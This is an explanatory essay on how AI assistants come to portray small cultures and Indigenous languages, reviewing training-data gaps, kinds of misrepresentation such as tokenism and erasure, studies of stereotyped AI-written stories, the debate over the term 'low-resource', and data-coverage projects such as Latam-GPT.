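# Representing small cultures and Indigenous languages in AI assistants without tokenism or distortion

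## What small cultures and languages are, and how an assistant comes to describe them

An AI assistant is a conversational program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that runs on a large language model. The model learns from a large collection of text, most of it from the web, and an assistant's knowledge of a people depends largely on what that collection contains about them. It contains novels, court rulings, recipes and accounts of family quarrels from France and Japan, mostly by French and Japanese writers. It contains far less about most of the world's peoples, and outsiders wrote a large part of that material. Assistants still answer questions about these peoples, write stories about them and produce sentences in their languages.

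### Who is meant

Indigenous peoples are the main case. The United Nations estimates that there are about 476 million Indigenous people in 90 countries, and that they speak the great majority of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. No UN body has adopted an official definition of "Indigenous", so the organisation uses a set of characteristics instead. An Indigenous person identifies as Indigenous and is accepted as a member by the community. An Indigenous people has roots in a society older than colonial or settler rule, strong ties to a territory, and its own institutions, language and beliefs. A UN fact sheet gives the Lakota, the Maya, the Inuit, the Māori and the Sámi as examples.

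For a language model, a culture is small if its people have little text of their own in the training data, and population is a poor guide to that. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025) compares Javanese, which has more than 69 million speakers, with Icelandic, which has about 320,000 but a far larger presence online.

*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes a public collection of training text in more than a thousand languages other than English, drawn from eleven years of web archives. Icelandic has 1.7 billion words in it, or 10.3 gigabytes. Javanese is not among the 80 largest languages listed, although Latin is, and the smallest of those 80 has 2.4 gigabytes. That works out to about 32,000 bytes of text for each speaker of Icelandic and fewer than 35 for each speaker of Javanese (a byte is roughly a letter). Javanese has far more speakers,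 but the Javanese are the small culture when size is measured by available text.

Languages with more speakers tend to have more text, but not consistently. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) reports a correlation of 0.52 between a language's number of speakers and its number of Wikipedia articles, where 1 would be a perfect match. Article counts can also mislead. Cebuano and Waray, two languages of the Philippines, have some of the largest Wikipedias, but *Lost in Translation* (2023) reports that a single bot translated most of the articles.

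Khanna and Li sort all 7,613 living languages by digital presence and by "vitality", which combines the number of speakers with whether children still learn the language. They class 27 percent as "Invisible Giants", strong in daily life and nearly absent online. Few of these resemble Javanese or are as large as the name suggests, because Khanna and Li divide the languages at the median, and a language can be above the median with far fewer than a million speakers. Their underlying finding, that healthy languages can be missing from the web, still holds.

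### From source text to answer

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across the whole collection. In doing so, it picks up grammar, facts and associations. If "Sámi" stands near "reindeer" in most passages where it occurs, the model becomes more likely to predict one after the other.

Preparing the collection works less well for some languages than for others. Penedo and colleagues started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their software extracted the text, guessed the language of each document, and removed near-copies and documents that looked like junk. Guessing the language fails most often for small languages. When a small language is related to a large one, documents in the large language can be mislabeled as the small one, and these sometimes made up more than 90 percent of the documents under the small language's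 label. After an extra filter for this fault, the collection covered 1,868 pairs of language and script, but only 474 had more than a thousand documents.

The remaining text comes from a narrow range of sources. In 70 percent of the pairs, more than half the documents came from Bible sites or Wikipedia and its sister projects, and mostly from the Bible. The sites include one for Aboriginal Australian Bibles and another for the Torres Strait. This is partly because little other text exists. But the language-identification software was also trained on Bible text for many of these languages, often because no other clean text was available, so it probably recognises scripture more readily than everyday conversation.

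For many Indigenous languages, then, a model learns mainly from a missionary translation. *Modeling the Sacred* (2024) explains that such text is technically useful because the Bible exists in more than 2,000 languages and translators take great care over it. It also points out that the histories of sacred texts are sometimes tied to colonial projects, and that engineers have tended to ignore this. In *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence to Vitalize Endangered Indigenous Languages* (2024), researchers in Brazil used New Testament verses in 39 Indigenous languages for laboratory experiments. They called the data potentially "toxic" and ruled it out in principle for any working product unless the community explicitly agreed. *Exploring Performance Variations in Finetuned Translators of Ultra-Low Resource Languages* (2025) takes a stricter approach, leaving out religious text altogether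 and using other material with the consent of its writers.

An assistant's description of a people depends on text about them as well as text in their language. When it answers in English about the Sámi, it draws mainly on English text about them. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that where developers release or describe their training data, English often makes up at least 90 percent of it. Much of the English text about the Sámi comes from ethnographers, travel writers and officials, who each have a reason to dwell on what sets a people apart. Nordnorge's travel page *The Sami are the indigenous people of the north* gives reindeer herding its own heading, followed by the heading "Not all Sami are reindeer herders". The OECD's description of the Sámi economy in northern Sweden begins with reindeer husbandry, goes on to fishing, hunting, handicrafts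 and cultural industries, and reaches newer trades last. Neither text is wrong, but a few thousand like them will teach a model that reindeer are the thing to mention about the Sámi.

People from small cultures also write about themselves in large languages, and software that labels text by language cannot identify that writing as theirs. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (Nigatu et al., 2024) reports that of about 300,000 Cherokee in the United States, around 2,000 speak Cherokee. Most of what Cherokee people write about their own lives must therefore be in English.

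After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. This turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows requests and keeps a certain manner. Developers also use fine-tuning to correct faults they have noticed, but it improves a model's manner more than its knowledge. A few thousand examples can teach a model to mention a people respectfully, but they seldom make up for a lack of text about that people. Biderman and colleagues argue more broadly that such late repairs leave the underlying bias in place. For example, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men when users asked for a "CEO". OpenAI responded by adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' requests without telling them, which made the pictures more varied but did not change the model's own associations.

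### One story, several ways to get it wrong

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a short story about a Sámi engineer. The Sámi are the Indigenous people of northern Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia's Kola peninsula. The OECD estimates that there are 70,000 to 80,000 Sámi, most of them in Norway. By Nordnorge's count, about 2,600 people there make a living from herding reindeer, fewer than one in thirteen of Norway's Sámi. Life in Norway's *The Sami People* describes how many of the others have moved to northern towns or the Oslo area and work in other professions. An engineer is also a realistic character, since the Sámi AI Lab develops AI applications and services with the stated aim of Sámi self-determination.

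In the story, an engineer named Elle inspects dams for a power company. The story can portray her badly in several ways, and the usual terms for these failures have different meanings.

*Distortion*, the broadest of these terms, covers any false or misleading portrayal. For example, Elle might quote a supposedly old Sámi proverb that the model made up, or greet her boss with a word that doesn't exist in any Sámi language.

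A *stereotype* is a fixed, over-general belief about a group. An example is when Elle distrusts her instruments and reads the weather from the wind because the Sámi are supposedly close to nature. *Flattening* shows a group as more uniform than it is, and can happen without such a belief. For example, Elle's grandmother on the coast, her colleague from the south and her cousin in Oslo might all be shown speaking the same Sámi language and remembering the same childhood among the reindeer herds. In fact, there are several Sámi languages, and most Sámi families traditionally lived from a mix of fishing, livestock and hunting.

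*Caricature* exaggerates the traits that set a group apart until they crowd out everything else. Elle wears embroidered dress to the site meeting, sings a traditional joik on top of the dam, hurries home to the reindeer and never opens a spreadsheet. Each detail could be true of somebody, so caricature is harder to catch than an invented proverb, though researchers have tried to measure it. *Tokenism* adds a visible sign of a culture without knowledge of it, relevance to the request or any say for its people. The story calls Elle Sámi in its first line and has her say "bures", a North Sámi hello, but the rest could describe an engineer from Ohio. The words OpenAI added to DALL-E 2 prompts come close to automating this.

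*Erasure* leaves out or plays down something that the output should reflect, in a way that repeats past injustice. The second condition is what separates it from ordinary omission, and it is also the hard one to pin down. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, broke the idea into six components that anyone who alleges erasure should be able to fill in. In their definition, erasure is a de-emphasis of some target. It occurs in an object of analysis that ought to reflect certain base knowledge, and it shows by comparison with an alternative that does less to reproduce a set of unjust background conditions. Suppose the assistant's story opens with "Elle, a Norwegian engineer" and never mentions the Sámi at all:

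| Component | What it settles | In Elle's story |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Who or what has faded from view | Elle's being Sámi |
| Object of analysis | Where to look | The finished story |
| Background conditions | The past pattern that the output should not repeat | Norway's long policy of pressing Sámi people to give up their languages and become Norwegian |
| Base knowledge | What the output ought to reflect | The request, which names a Sámi engineer, and the fact that Sámi people hold such jobs |
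| Alternative | A version that repeats the pattern less | Elle stays Sámi, and it shows where it would in a life like hers: in her name, or in the language she speaks with her father on the phone |
| De-emphasis | The difference between the two versions | "Norwegian" has taken the place of "Sámi" |

A system can be accused of erasing only what is in its base knowledge. A program that summarises an article, for example, cannot erase a nationality that the article never gave. This rule excuses fewer of an assistant's omissions, because users expect it to draw on knowledge of the world at large. Liu and colleagues allow that base knowledge may include even knowledge in languages the system cannot read.

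A text can also de-emphasize something in subtler ways than deleting it. Their example is a news summary that says a man "died in an officer-involved shooting", when it would be better to say that police officers shot and killed him. Elle's story could similarly obscure the Sámi protests against the Alta river dam around 1980 by mentioning "some disagreement" and leaving out who objected. A text can also use a false label or a vague description, or give other matters so much weight that readers overlook the target.

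The definition's weak point is the alternative. The same researchers reviewed nine papers on erasure in language technology and found that the papers rarely spelled out what a better output would be. Someone has to do this for Elle, and the definition doesn't specify who. A developer in California and a reader in Kautokeino, a mostly Sámi municipality, may well write different stories.

Repairs go wrong because of that gap. A developer who notices that Sámi characters keep turning into Norwegians might train the model to make them recognisably Sámi. The most recognisable sign in the training text is a reindeer, so the model adds reindeer and Elle becomes a caricature. If the developer then forbids reindeer, she may become a Norwegian again. One story with reindeer does no harm, especially if they belong there, as they would if Elle designed tracking collars for her cousin's herd. The problem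 appears across many stories, when nine in ten Sámi engineers are also part-time herders. Stories need not match a census, and herding means more to many Sámi families than the number of herders suggests. Liu and colleagues themselves question a study that measured erasure by comparing how often a model named a country with that country's share of the world's English speakers. Still, a gap this wide would need some justification, and frequent mentions of herding on travel pages are a poor one.

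The Sámi Parliament, Norway's elected Sámi assembly, called in *Side event for Permanent Forum 2026* (2026) for both the inclusion of Sámi people, languages and expertise in the national AI programme and data accurate enough to avoid stereotyping Indigenous peoples.

### The quarrel over "low-resource"

Engineers call a language "low-resource" when it has little digital text or speech for training models. Critics find the term vague, and some find it insulting.

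*Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* (2021) argues that researchers have never defined "low-resourced" and apply it to almost any language except English, sometimes to make a dull paper look interesting. Nigatu and colleagues read 150 papers from 2017 to 2023 and found that the label referred to four different things: politics and money; people and devices; data, linguistic descriptions and software; and the community's say in what gets built. One of those papers applies the label to Quechua, which has millions of speakers.

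Two languages with the same rating for data can need different kinds of help. Kalaallisut, the official language of Greenland, has about 50,000 speakers and firm institutional backing, while Cherokee is endangered but has better digital support. More software would help Kalaallisut, but Cherokee's greatest need is more speakers.

Speakers have objected to the term "low-resource". In *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, Mahelona (2022), speaking for the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media in New Zealand, called it insulting to describe a community this way while it still has living native speakers. Mahelona's preferred term is "under resourced". Te Hiku had by then gathered 3,500 hours of partly labelled audio, in addition to hundreds of old tapes, so "low" did not fit what it owned. Khanna and Li also object on political grounds, arguing that "low-resource" makes scarcity look like a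 natural property of the language and hides the investment decisions that produced it.

The critics disagree on a replacement. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) argues on grammatical grounds that "low resource" names a permanent trait, whereas "low-resourced" names a state that a language can leave, as Arabic did. It therefore recommends "low-resourced", which Mahelona rejects. "Under-resourced" seems the better choice, since it implies that somebody could have supplied more. But it is still vague, as Nigatu and colleagues note, and a writer who uses either word still has to state which resource is missing.

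### Three views of what to do

Supporters of *wider coverage* argue that assistants portray small cultures badly because they have seen too little, and that developers should add more text and speech and give it more weight in training. Supporters of *community control* argue that each people should decide what assistants learn about it and on what terms. They appeal to Indigenous data sovereignty and to free, prior and informed consent, both of which the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs endorses in *International Day of the World's Indigenous Peoples 2025* (2025). Supporters of *restraint* argue that assistants should produce less where they know little, partly because, as *Indigenous language technology in the age of machine learning* (2024) warns, machines could come to write most of the online text in Indigenous languages, and nobody could then trust that text as a record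 of how people speak.

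## How assistants portray small cultures

Supporters of all three views agree that assistants portray small cultures badly. Researchers have tested this mostly in English, by having models write stories, describe places or edit text and then looking for gaps and mistakes. Only some of these studies concern Indigenous peoples, and those are small or a few years old. The most careful measurements come from India and concern far larger groups.

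### Native Americans in half a million stories

Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024), in *Laissez-Faire Harms*, collected 500,000 very short stories from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2 between August and November 2023. Their 100 prompts described everyday scenes in the United States, at school, at work, and between friends, siblings or partners. No prompt mentioned race, so the characters' backgrounds were up to the model. Half of the prompts had no power difference, such as one about a student who excels in science. The other half put one character in a stronger position, such as a doctor treating a patient or a star student tutoring a struggling one.

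To estimate the characters' race, the researchers looked up their first names in the records of 27 million Florida voters, which include each voter's stated race. The models used almost no names for which more than 10 percent of bearers are American Indian or Alaska Native. But hardly any first name could meet that threshold, because Native people are a small share of Florida's voters and many have common names like Sarah or John. This method would have counted a Native character named Sarah as mostly white.

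A search for particular words gave clearer results. "Native American" appears in 109 of the stories, about one in 4,600. In 68 of these, the term refers only to a historical topic that a class is studying. A Native American has the stronger role in 19 stories, and in 18 of those the character teaches someone an antique hobby. In one by ChatGPT 4, a Native American named Dale shows Jon, a curious New Yorker, how to make dreamcatchers, using sacred feathers and sharing tales of the ancestors. "Inuit" appears in 13 stories, and 12 of them are about a sick patient. In the one that Shieh and colleagues print, an American doctor treats an unnamed elder by lantern light in a remote Alaskan village. The elder never speaks and expresses thanks with a smile. In a 2025 summary, Shieh and colleagues list the "noble savage", a person shown as uncivilised and admired for it, among the stereotypes they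 found.

The prompts explain part of this. Dale's story answered a prompt about someone teaching a friend a new hobby, and the elder's answered one about a patient in need of critical care. But the model introduced dreamcatchers as the hobby when it could have used chess, and it made the patient Inuit but never the doctor. The counts of 19 and 13 are also very small for a study of this size.

In *The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms*, Vassel, Shieh and colleagues (2024) examined more closely the 150,000 stories that came from classroom prompts. Only 47 mention Native Americans, and more than 75 percent of those treat them as historical objects of study. In one, an exemplary student called Amy writes essays full of empathy for displaced Native Americans. The few living Native students tend to be portrayed as exceptional. Ben, from a Chicago suburb, "defied stereotypes", won a national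 economics contest and went to Harvard. This is meant as praise, but it only works if a Native student who is good at economics is a surprise. Vassel and colleagues chose their examples for being egregious, and their figure isn't independent confirmation of the larger study because both drew on the same collection of stories.

The low number of mentions can't settle whether this is erasure as Liu and colleagues define it, because most characters in such short stories have no stated background at all. The content of the 109 stories is better evidence. Most of them treat Native peoples as belonging to the past, as Americans have long done. A story in which a Native student simply takes the economics class would do this less.

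### Newer models, and what Hawaiian teachers noticed

These findings describe five models that developers have long since replaced, and nobody seems to have repeated the study on models from 2025 or 2026. Related work suggests that the ethnic makeup of the characters has changed. In 2023, judging by names, white people made up 71 to 84 percent of characters in stories without a difference in power. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) reports that characters of Asian and Pacific Islander descent were over-represented in stories by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 Turbo, especially in science, healthcare and management. People of European descent generally came second. But we can't tell whether any Samoans appeared, because the first category combines them with Chinese and Indians.

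For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025), Rettberg and Wigers had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini write 11,800 stories about people of 236 nationalities. According to *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026), a study of Indian oral traditions that summarises their work, nearly all of the stories have the same plot, in which the main character reconnects with a small community and resolves a minor conflict without violence. This is flattening on a large scale, although the stories are about nationalities and not Indigenous peoples as such.

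The study that comes closest to a later check of how assistants portray an Indigenous people is from Hawaiʻi, where public schools must include Hawaiian language and culture. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops in March 2025 where 22 public school educators on Oʻahu were shown output that ChatGPT and Gemini had produced that month. One example, a math puzzle requested for fifth graders in Honolulu, had Malia and her friends picking pineapples. Participants said that they often saw pineapples in AI output, that the fruit did not represent them, and that some might find it offensive because of its part in the colonization of Hawaiʻi. They would have preferred *kalo* (taro), which their students know from daily life.

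Another request was about Captain James Cook's relationship with Hawaiʻi. ChatGPT answered that the islanders welcomed him at first, that tensions grew, and that his visit "ended tragically" with his death. It left out that Cook had tried to kidnap Kalaniʻōpuʻu, the island's ruling chief, and that his crew brought diseases that killed thousands of Native Hawaiians. Each sentence is defensible, but a reader would not learn why Cook was killed. Liu and colleagues note that such omissions can harm people other than those whose actions are left out. Here, playing down what Cook did harms Hawaiians.

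Half of the participants had already run into bias when using AI for their teaching. One said that AI pictures of Hawaiʻi always included hula skirts, even when nobody had asked for them. Another had ChatGPT organise traditional stories for the school year and found that it had confused two about Maui, one on finding the islands and one on the sun. The researchers grouped the complaints under five headings: wrong facts, shallow depiction, Western versions of history, lack of diversity, and Hawaiian culture presented as historical rather than living. The last matches the findings of the 2023 story studies. The workshops show that these faults outlasted the 2023 models, but not how common they are, because the researchers picked their examples to start a discussion and worked with only 22 educators on one island.

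An Australian study, *Generative AI and Australian First Nations Representation* (McMaster, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), used even fewer people. It told AI tools to write as an Australian First Nations person, an instruction the paper itself calls problematic. Four researchers then analysed their own responses to the results, a method called collaborative autoethnography. They found the output superficial and often culturally insensitive, and it tended to flatten Australia's many First Nations into one people. The method can catch faults that an outsider might miss, but it gives no error rate, and asking a tool to impersonate somebody probably brings out more stereotypes than asking it for information. *Stereotypically Yours* (Claire, Shi and colleagues), a September 2026 audit of AI companions, also used personas, and two of the three models it tested gave Indigenous men higher aggression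 scores than white men.

Caricature is easiest to see in pictures. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025) describes prompts for people wearing caps that produced baseball caps for "American" people and feathered headgear for "Indigenous American" people. In images set in Parliament, the Americans sat on chairs while the Indigenous Americans gathered around a fire.

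### Stories set in India, and how often they go wrong

For an error rate one has to turn to a much larger population. Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *TALES*, studied stories about people from particular cities, towns and villages in India. They began by asking 24 people, in focus groups and individual surveys, to read stories that GPT-4 had set in their own regions and to mark whatever seemed wrong. From the comments they built a list of seven kinds of misrepresentation:

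| Kind | What a story contained | The reader's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | A wedding guest wears a *mundavalya* | Only the bride and groom wear one |
| Unlikely scenario | The streets of Pune are decorated for a wedding | No family is that rich |
| Cliché | Filter coffee is a staple of every South Indian home | Many people prefer tea |
| Oversimplification | Floor art at a Kolkata wedding is called *rangoli* | The local art is *alpana* |
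| Factual error | A boy rides a camel into the desert at the edge of Jodhpur | There is no desert there |
| Linguistic inaccuracy | A woman is addressed as *phuphaji* | The word means an uncle |
| Logical error | The priest at a Hindu temple is called Father Thomas | He would belong in a church |

The list separates faults that a fact-checker would catch from those that only someone with local experience would notice. Clichés and caricatures can be accurate. One reader from Amritsar objected to a meal that combined two famous Punjabi dishes, because people there usually eat them separately. Another participant summed up several stories by saying that "the writer is not from India".

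In the main study, 108 annotators from 71 places each read five stories, 540 in all, set in the place they knew best. The stories were about 1,000 words long and written in English or one of 13 Indian languages. They came from six models: GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Aya, whose developers built it to be multicultural. The annotators marked at least one misrepresentation in 88 percent of the stories and an average of 5.42 per story, or roughly one for every five sentences.

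Stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 people contained about one more error than stories set in big cities, and wrong customs and facts accounted for most of the increase. Language made a larger difference. The models made about four times as many errors in languages such as Telugu and Marathi as in English, and most of the added errors were in spelling, grammar and wording. Cultural inaccuracies fell from 0.8 per story in English to 0.4 because the stories in these other languages mentioned fewer local foods, clothes and customs.

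A model can lower its error count by leaving the culture out. Llama made the fewest errors per story, 3.5, but it also mentioned the fewest cultural items, about 46, and got 8.6 percent of them wrong. Gemini made 3.9 errors while mentioning 87 items, and got 4.5 percent of them wrong. Readers found Gemini's stories the easiest to relate to, but a ranking by error count alone would put Llama's blander stories first. A professional writer quoted in *Fabula* (2026), a study of AI tools for storytelling, got a similarly bland result after asking a model to make a character Muslim. In a clear case of tokenism, the model gave the character a generic Muslim name and left the story unchanged.

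The 88 percent figure needs careful interpretation. Each story had only one reader, who was asked to find faults, and some of the marks must reflect personal taste. Bhagat and colleagues did not have the annotators read stories by human authors, so nobody knows how many faults they would find in, say, a Delhi novelist's story about a village in Odisha. Some of the prompts also made it hard to keep traditions in the background, such as one that asked for a story about a family introducing a tourist to its unfamiliar traditions.

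### Knowing a custom and still getting it wrong

The most useful result in *TALES* is about what caused the errors. Bhagat and colleagues turned the annotators' marks into 1,683 quiz questions, which local people checked and corrected. For example, one story had placed the statue of Paona Brajabashi, a hero of Manipur, at the Polo Ground, so one question asks where the statue stands. The researchers then gave the quiz to the same six models. If the models had made their mistakes because they lacked the knowledge, they should have failed.

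The models answered most of the questions correctly, averaging 77 percent in English and 60 percent in Indian languages. Because the full set includes mistakes that other models had made, the researchers also tested each model on questions drawn from its own stories, and the English average was about the same. GPT-4.1 correctly answered 76 percent of the questions about its own errors, and Llama 87 percent of those about its own.

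These scores probably overstate what the models know. About 43 percent of the English questions were true-or-false or multiple-choice, so models could get some right by guessing. A question such as "Which sentence presents a cliché?" also reveals that there is a cliché to find. But guessing can't explain most of the correct answers, so missing knowledge doesn't explain all the errors.

Bhagat and colleagues do not settle why a model's stories fail to reflect facts it can state when asked. One plausible reason is that models learn to continue a text the way similar texts continue. A request for a story set in South India resembles the openings of many existing stories and travel pieces, in which coffee and jasmine are common, so the model includes them too. A direct question about what people drink resembles a different sort of text, so the answer may differ. In the same way, an assistant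 might answer correctly that few Sámi herd reindeer and still give Elle, the Sámi engineer, a herd.

If that is right, adding text about a people will fix only some of the errors, because a model can have the right fact in its training data and still produce the cliché. For Indigenous peoples, though, missing knowledge probably causes more of the errors than it does for Indians who use English. The quiz scores were lower in Indian languages, and the stories about small towns contained more wrong facts. Most Indigenous peoples have much less text than Telugu speakers do. Nobody has run the same comparison of stories and quiz answers for an Indigenous people.

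### Places that never come up

When a prompt names a town, the resulting stories can't show which towns the model would never mention on its own. *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (Qadri, Davani and colleagues, 2025) tests for such gaps, which it calls omission, and for shallow description, which it calls simplification. It used PaLM and PaLM 2, Google models from 2022 and 2023, so its numbers are also out of date.

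To study simplification, Qadri and colleagues had PaLM write 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities around the world, then had paid raters in India note the themes of each. Eight of the ten cities with the highest scores for culture, meaning art, museums, architecture and the like, were in the West. Nine of the ten with the lowest scores were in Africa or Asia. Seven of the ten with the highest scores for economic themes, such as growth and poverty, were also on those two continents. The researchers acknowledge that the raters may have known little about many of the cities, but noting whether a text mentions museums takes no local knowledge.

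To test for omission, researchers asked applications built on PaLM 2 questions such as "I like art. Which city should I visit?" and collected 280 answers. Of these, 49 percent mentioned a city in Southern Europe and 41 percent mentioned one in Western Europe. Eight of the world's 22 regions never came up, including Polynesia, Melanesia and Micronesia. Sydney was the only city named in Australia and New Zealand, which left out Auckland, the city with the largest Polynesian population in the world.

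This is the closest the study comes to Indigenous peoples, and its design puts them at a disadvantage because Pacific islands have few large cities. Paris is a sensible answer for a person who likes art. The problem is the pattern across 280 answers rather than any single answer, and it is hard to say what the pattern should have been. Qadri and colleagues don't ask for every place to appear equally often, and they say that how an answer represents a place matters as much as whether it appears. A model that recommended Apia and Suva only for their beaches would reduce omission but not simplification.

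Omission also occurs within countries. *IndoBias* (2026), a test of bias in Indonesian languages, points out that large groups such as the Javanese may face well-documented stereotypes, while hundreds of smaller communities in Papua, Borneo and East Nusa Tenggara face "invisibility bias". A test that looks only for insulting associations will mostly miss this bias, because it will find few of them when a model hardly ever mentions a people.

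### What happens to a user's own words

Assistants also affect how users express their own culture when they edit what users write. In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) gave five small open models emails, posts and news articles in Indian, Singaporean, Nigerian and American English, and tracked 108 expressions typical of the first three varieties, such as "do the needful" in India and the particle "lah" in Singapore. When asked to make a text more professional and grammatical, the models removed 53 percent of these expressions. They removed forms of politeness most often, at 72 percent, changing "Respected sir" to "Hello", for example. They removed distinctive vocabulary least often, at 37 percent.

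The paper also gives a much lower overall erasure rate, about 10 percent. That figure averages over texts and three different instructions, and it probably includes many texts that contained no such expression, since the researchers found only 624 instances in 1,490 texts. The 53 percent figure is the relevant one for a user who wants to know whether an edit will keep "kindly".

Some users want this. A person who asks for a more professional email may be glad to see "do the needful" removed, and Navneet and colleagues did not ask any speakers what they preferred. But the drift also occurs when nobody asks for an edit. *Which India Survives Translation?* describes an experiment in which Indian and American writers received the same AI suggestions while writing about their own cultures. The similarity score between the two groups' texts rose from 0.48 to 0.54, almost entirely because the Indians'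 writing became more like the Americans'.

English in India and Nigeria has very many users, and nobody seems to have run these tests with Indigenous writers. The question still matters to them because many, like most Cherokee, write mainly in English. New Zealand English includes words from Māori. *LIBRA* (2025), a bias test built from more than 360,000 New Zealand articles, uses the example "My karani" ("my granny") to show how models struggle with local words. An assistant that doesn't recognise *karani* may well correct it.

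Telling the models to preserve "cultural voice & regional expressions" helped a little in tests by Navneet and colleagues. The average erasure rate fell by 29 percent, but in one model, the share of cases in which an expression stayed but lost its meaning rose from 8 to 23 percent. For example, "kindly" remained in the sentence but no longer conveyed the deference to a superior that it carries in Indian English.

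## The case for wider coverage

Supporters of wider coverage attribute most of these faults to missing data. They argue that a model falls back on the smiling elder in the lantern light because it was trained on very little text about the Inuit. They want more data, extra weight for it in training, and models tuned for particular cultures. The artist Refik Anadol, who worked with an Amazonian people but couldn't talk to them, asked at Davos in 2023 how anyone could create "an AI that doesn't know the whole of humanity".

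### From missing data to lost languages

People increasingly get information and public services through assistants and translation programs. A language that these programs handle badly loses some of its uses, and young people have less reason to speak it. Models get better at a language when developers train them on more of it. Adding a language to a large shared model costs less than building a separate one. If developers release the result openly, anybody can build on it.

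Singh and Kumar's *AdiBhashaa* (2025), a project on Indian tribal languages, starts from the premise that language models and translation systems "increasingly drive access to information". India's government acts on the same belief. Press Information Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence for Culture and Languages* (2026) describes Bhashini, a national platform that lets public bodies add translation and speech to their own services. It handles text in 36 languages and has answered more than 4 billion requests. At the Maha Kumbh, a vast Hindu pilgrimage, it ran a chatbot that gave directions in 11 languages, but pilgrims who spoke none of them as their own had to use another group's language. In most of the world, the idea that AI drives access to information is still partly a forecast. TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026) cites Microsoft's estimate that 18.8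 percent of working-age people worldwide used AI in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 16.2 percent of those in the Global South.

There is less evidence that poor AI support causes languages to lose speakers. The World Economic Forum's *Generative AI is trained on just a few of the world’s 7,000 languages* repeats a UNESCO figure of one language disappearing every fortnight, and suggests that generative AI could wipe out many languages or save them. But languages were disappearing long before chatbots, often because states and schools pressed children to give them up, and the Forum gives no example of a child who dropped a language because a program couldn't speak it. A phone that works only in Spanish or Hindi plausibly adds to the pressure, but nobody knows how much.

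Supporters of wider coverage can cite figures on the link between data and performance. *Harnessing Generative AI to preserve and promote Indigenous languages* (LLYC, 2025) summarises a study by LLYC, a marketing consultancy, with Microsoft and IDB Lab, the venture arm of the Inter-American Development Bank. Well-known models gave partly accurate answers to 54 percent of questions in Indigenous languages of the Americas, and the answers were up to four times shorter than those in Spanish. The study found a 91 percent correlation between the amount of digital content in a language and the quality of the answers. The correlation is strong, but languages with plenty of content also tend to have more speakers, more schooling and a settled spelling, any of which might improve the answers.

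Adding data to one language and measuring again is a better test. Singh and Kumar did this for four tribal languages, using 20,000 pairs of sentences in Hindi and the tribal language for each. Further training on the pairs produced "consistent, substantial gains" in translation for all four. The automatic tests used sentences held back from the same collection, so the gains may be smaller in everyday conversation. Better translation also doesn't necessarily lead to better stories, since the Indian story study found that the errors in models' stories often involved facts the models had already learned.

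Singh and Kumar's results also complicate the claim about cost. General assistants such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, given a few examples in the prompt, usually did worse than translation models trained further on the four languages. Using one general assistant for everybody would have been cheaper, but the specialised models were still a cheap option because they were built on multilingual systems that other teams had already released.

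Supporters of wider coverage give different reasons for it. Daniel Korn of Microsoft gave LLYC a commercial reason, saying that "clients around the world are demanding greater linguistic and cultural relevance". César Buenadicha of IDB Lab spoke of building tools that fit the region. The World Economic Forum wants governments and companies to invest in curated datasets for underrepresented languages, with local experts' help. Sonajharia Minz, an Oraon computer scientist from India, co-chairs a UNESCO programme on Indigenous knowledge. IC Magazine's *Indigenous Futures in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that Minz told an Indian newspaper that Indigenous languages "are awaiting urgent attention for revitalization". The programme is also about returning cultural heritage to its owners, so Minz's remark supports acting quickly more than it supports any particular company's model.

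### Latam-GPT and the Rapa Nui translator

Latam-GPT, developed by Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, is the best-known attempt to fix a region's portrayal with data. According to Context's *How Latam-GPT is building culturally relevant AI for the region*, engineers there had asked ChatGPT for the most recent relevant books from Chile. It offered little except Pablo Neruda, who died in 1973, and some of the titles didn't exist. Later versions of ChatGPT added Gabriela Mistral and José Donoso, who aren't recent either.

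CENIA built Latam-GPT by continuing the pretraining of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on about 297 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) from 20 countries. More than 75 institutions helped gather the material. Dawn's *Chile launches Latam-GPT* puts the cost at $550,000, most of it from CENIA and CAF, a regional development bank. CENIA presented the model in February 2026 and released it in June.

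Accounts of Latam-GPT's Indigenous language coverage conflict. IC Magazine lists Mapuche, Rapa Nui, Guaraní, Nahuatl and Quechua among its training languages, and Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* also describes a corpus that includes Indigenous languages. But the model card, reproduced on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists only Spanish, Portuguese and English as supported languages, with "limited performance" in any other. At the launch, Euronews (2026) described Indigenous languages as an aim for later. Both accounts could be true if the corpus contains some text in Indigenous languages but too little to be useful. CENIA had published neither the corpus nor a technical report when it released the model, so outsiders couldn't check. The card does list "Indigenous peoples" among the subjects of the training data, along with gastronomy and sports. For now,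 then, Latam-GPT learns about the Mapuche mostly from Spanish text, as older models did.

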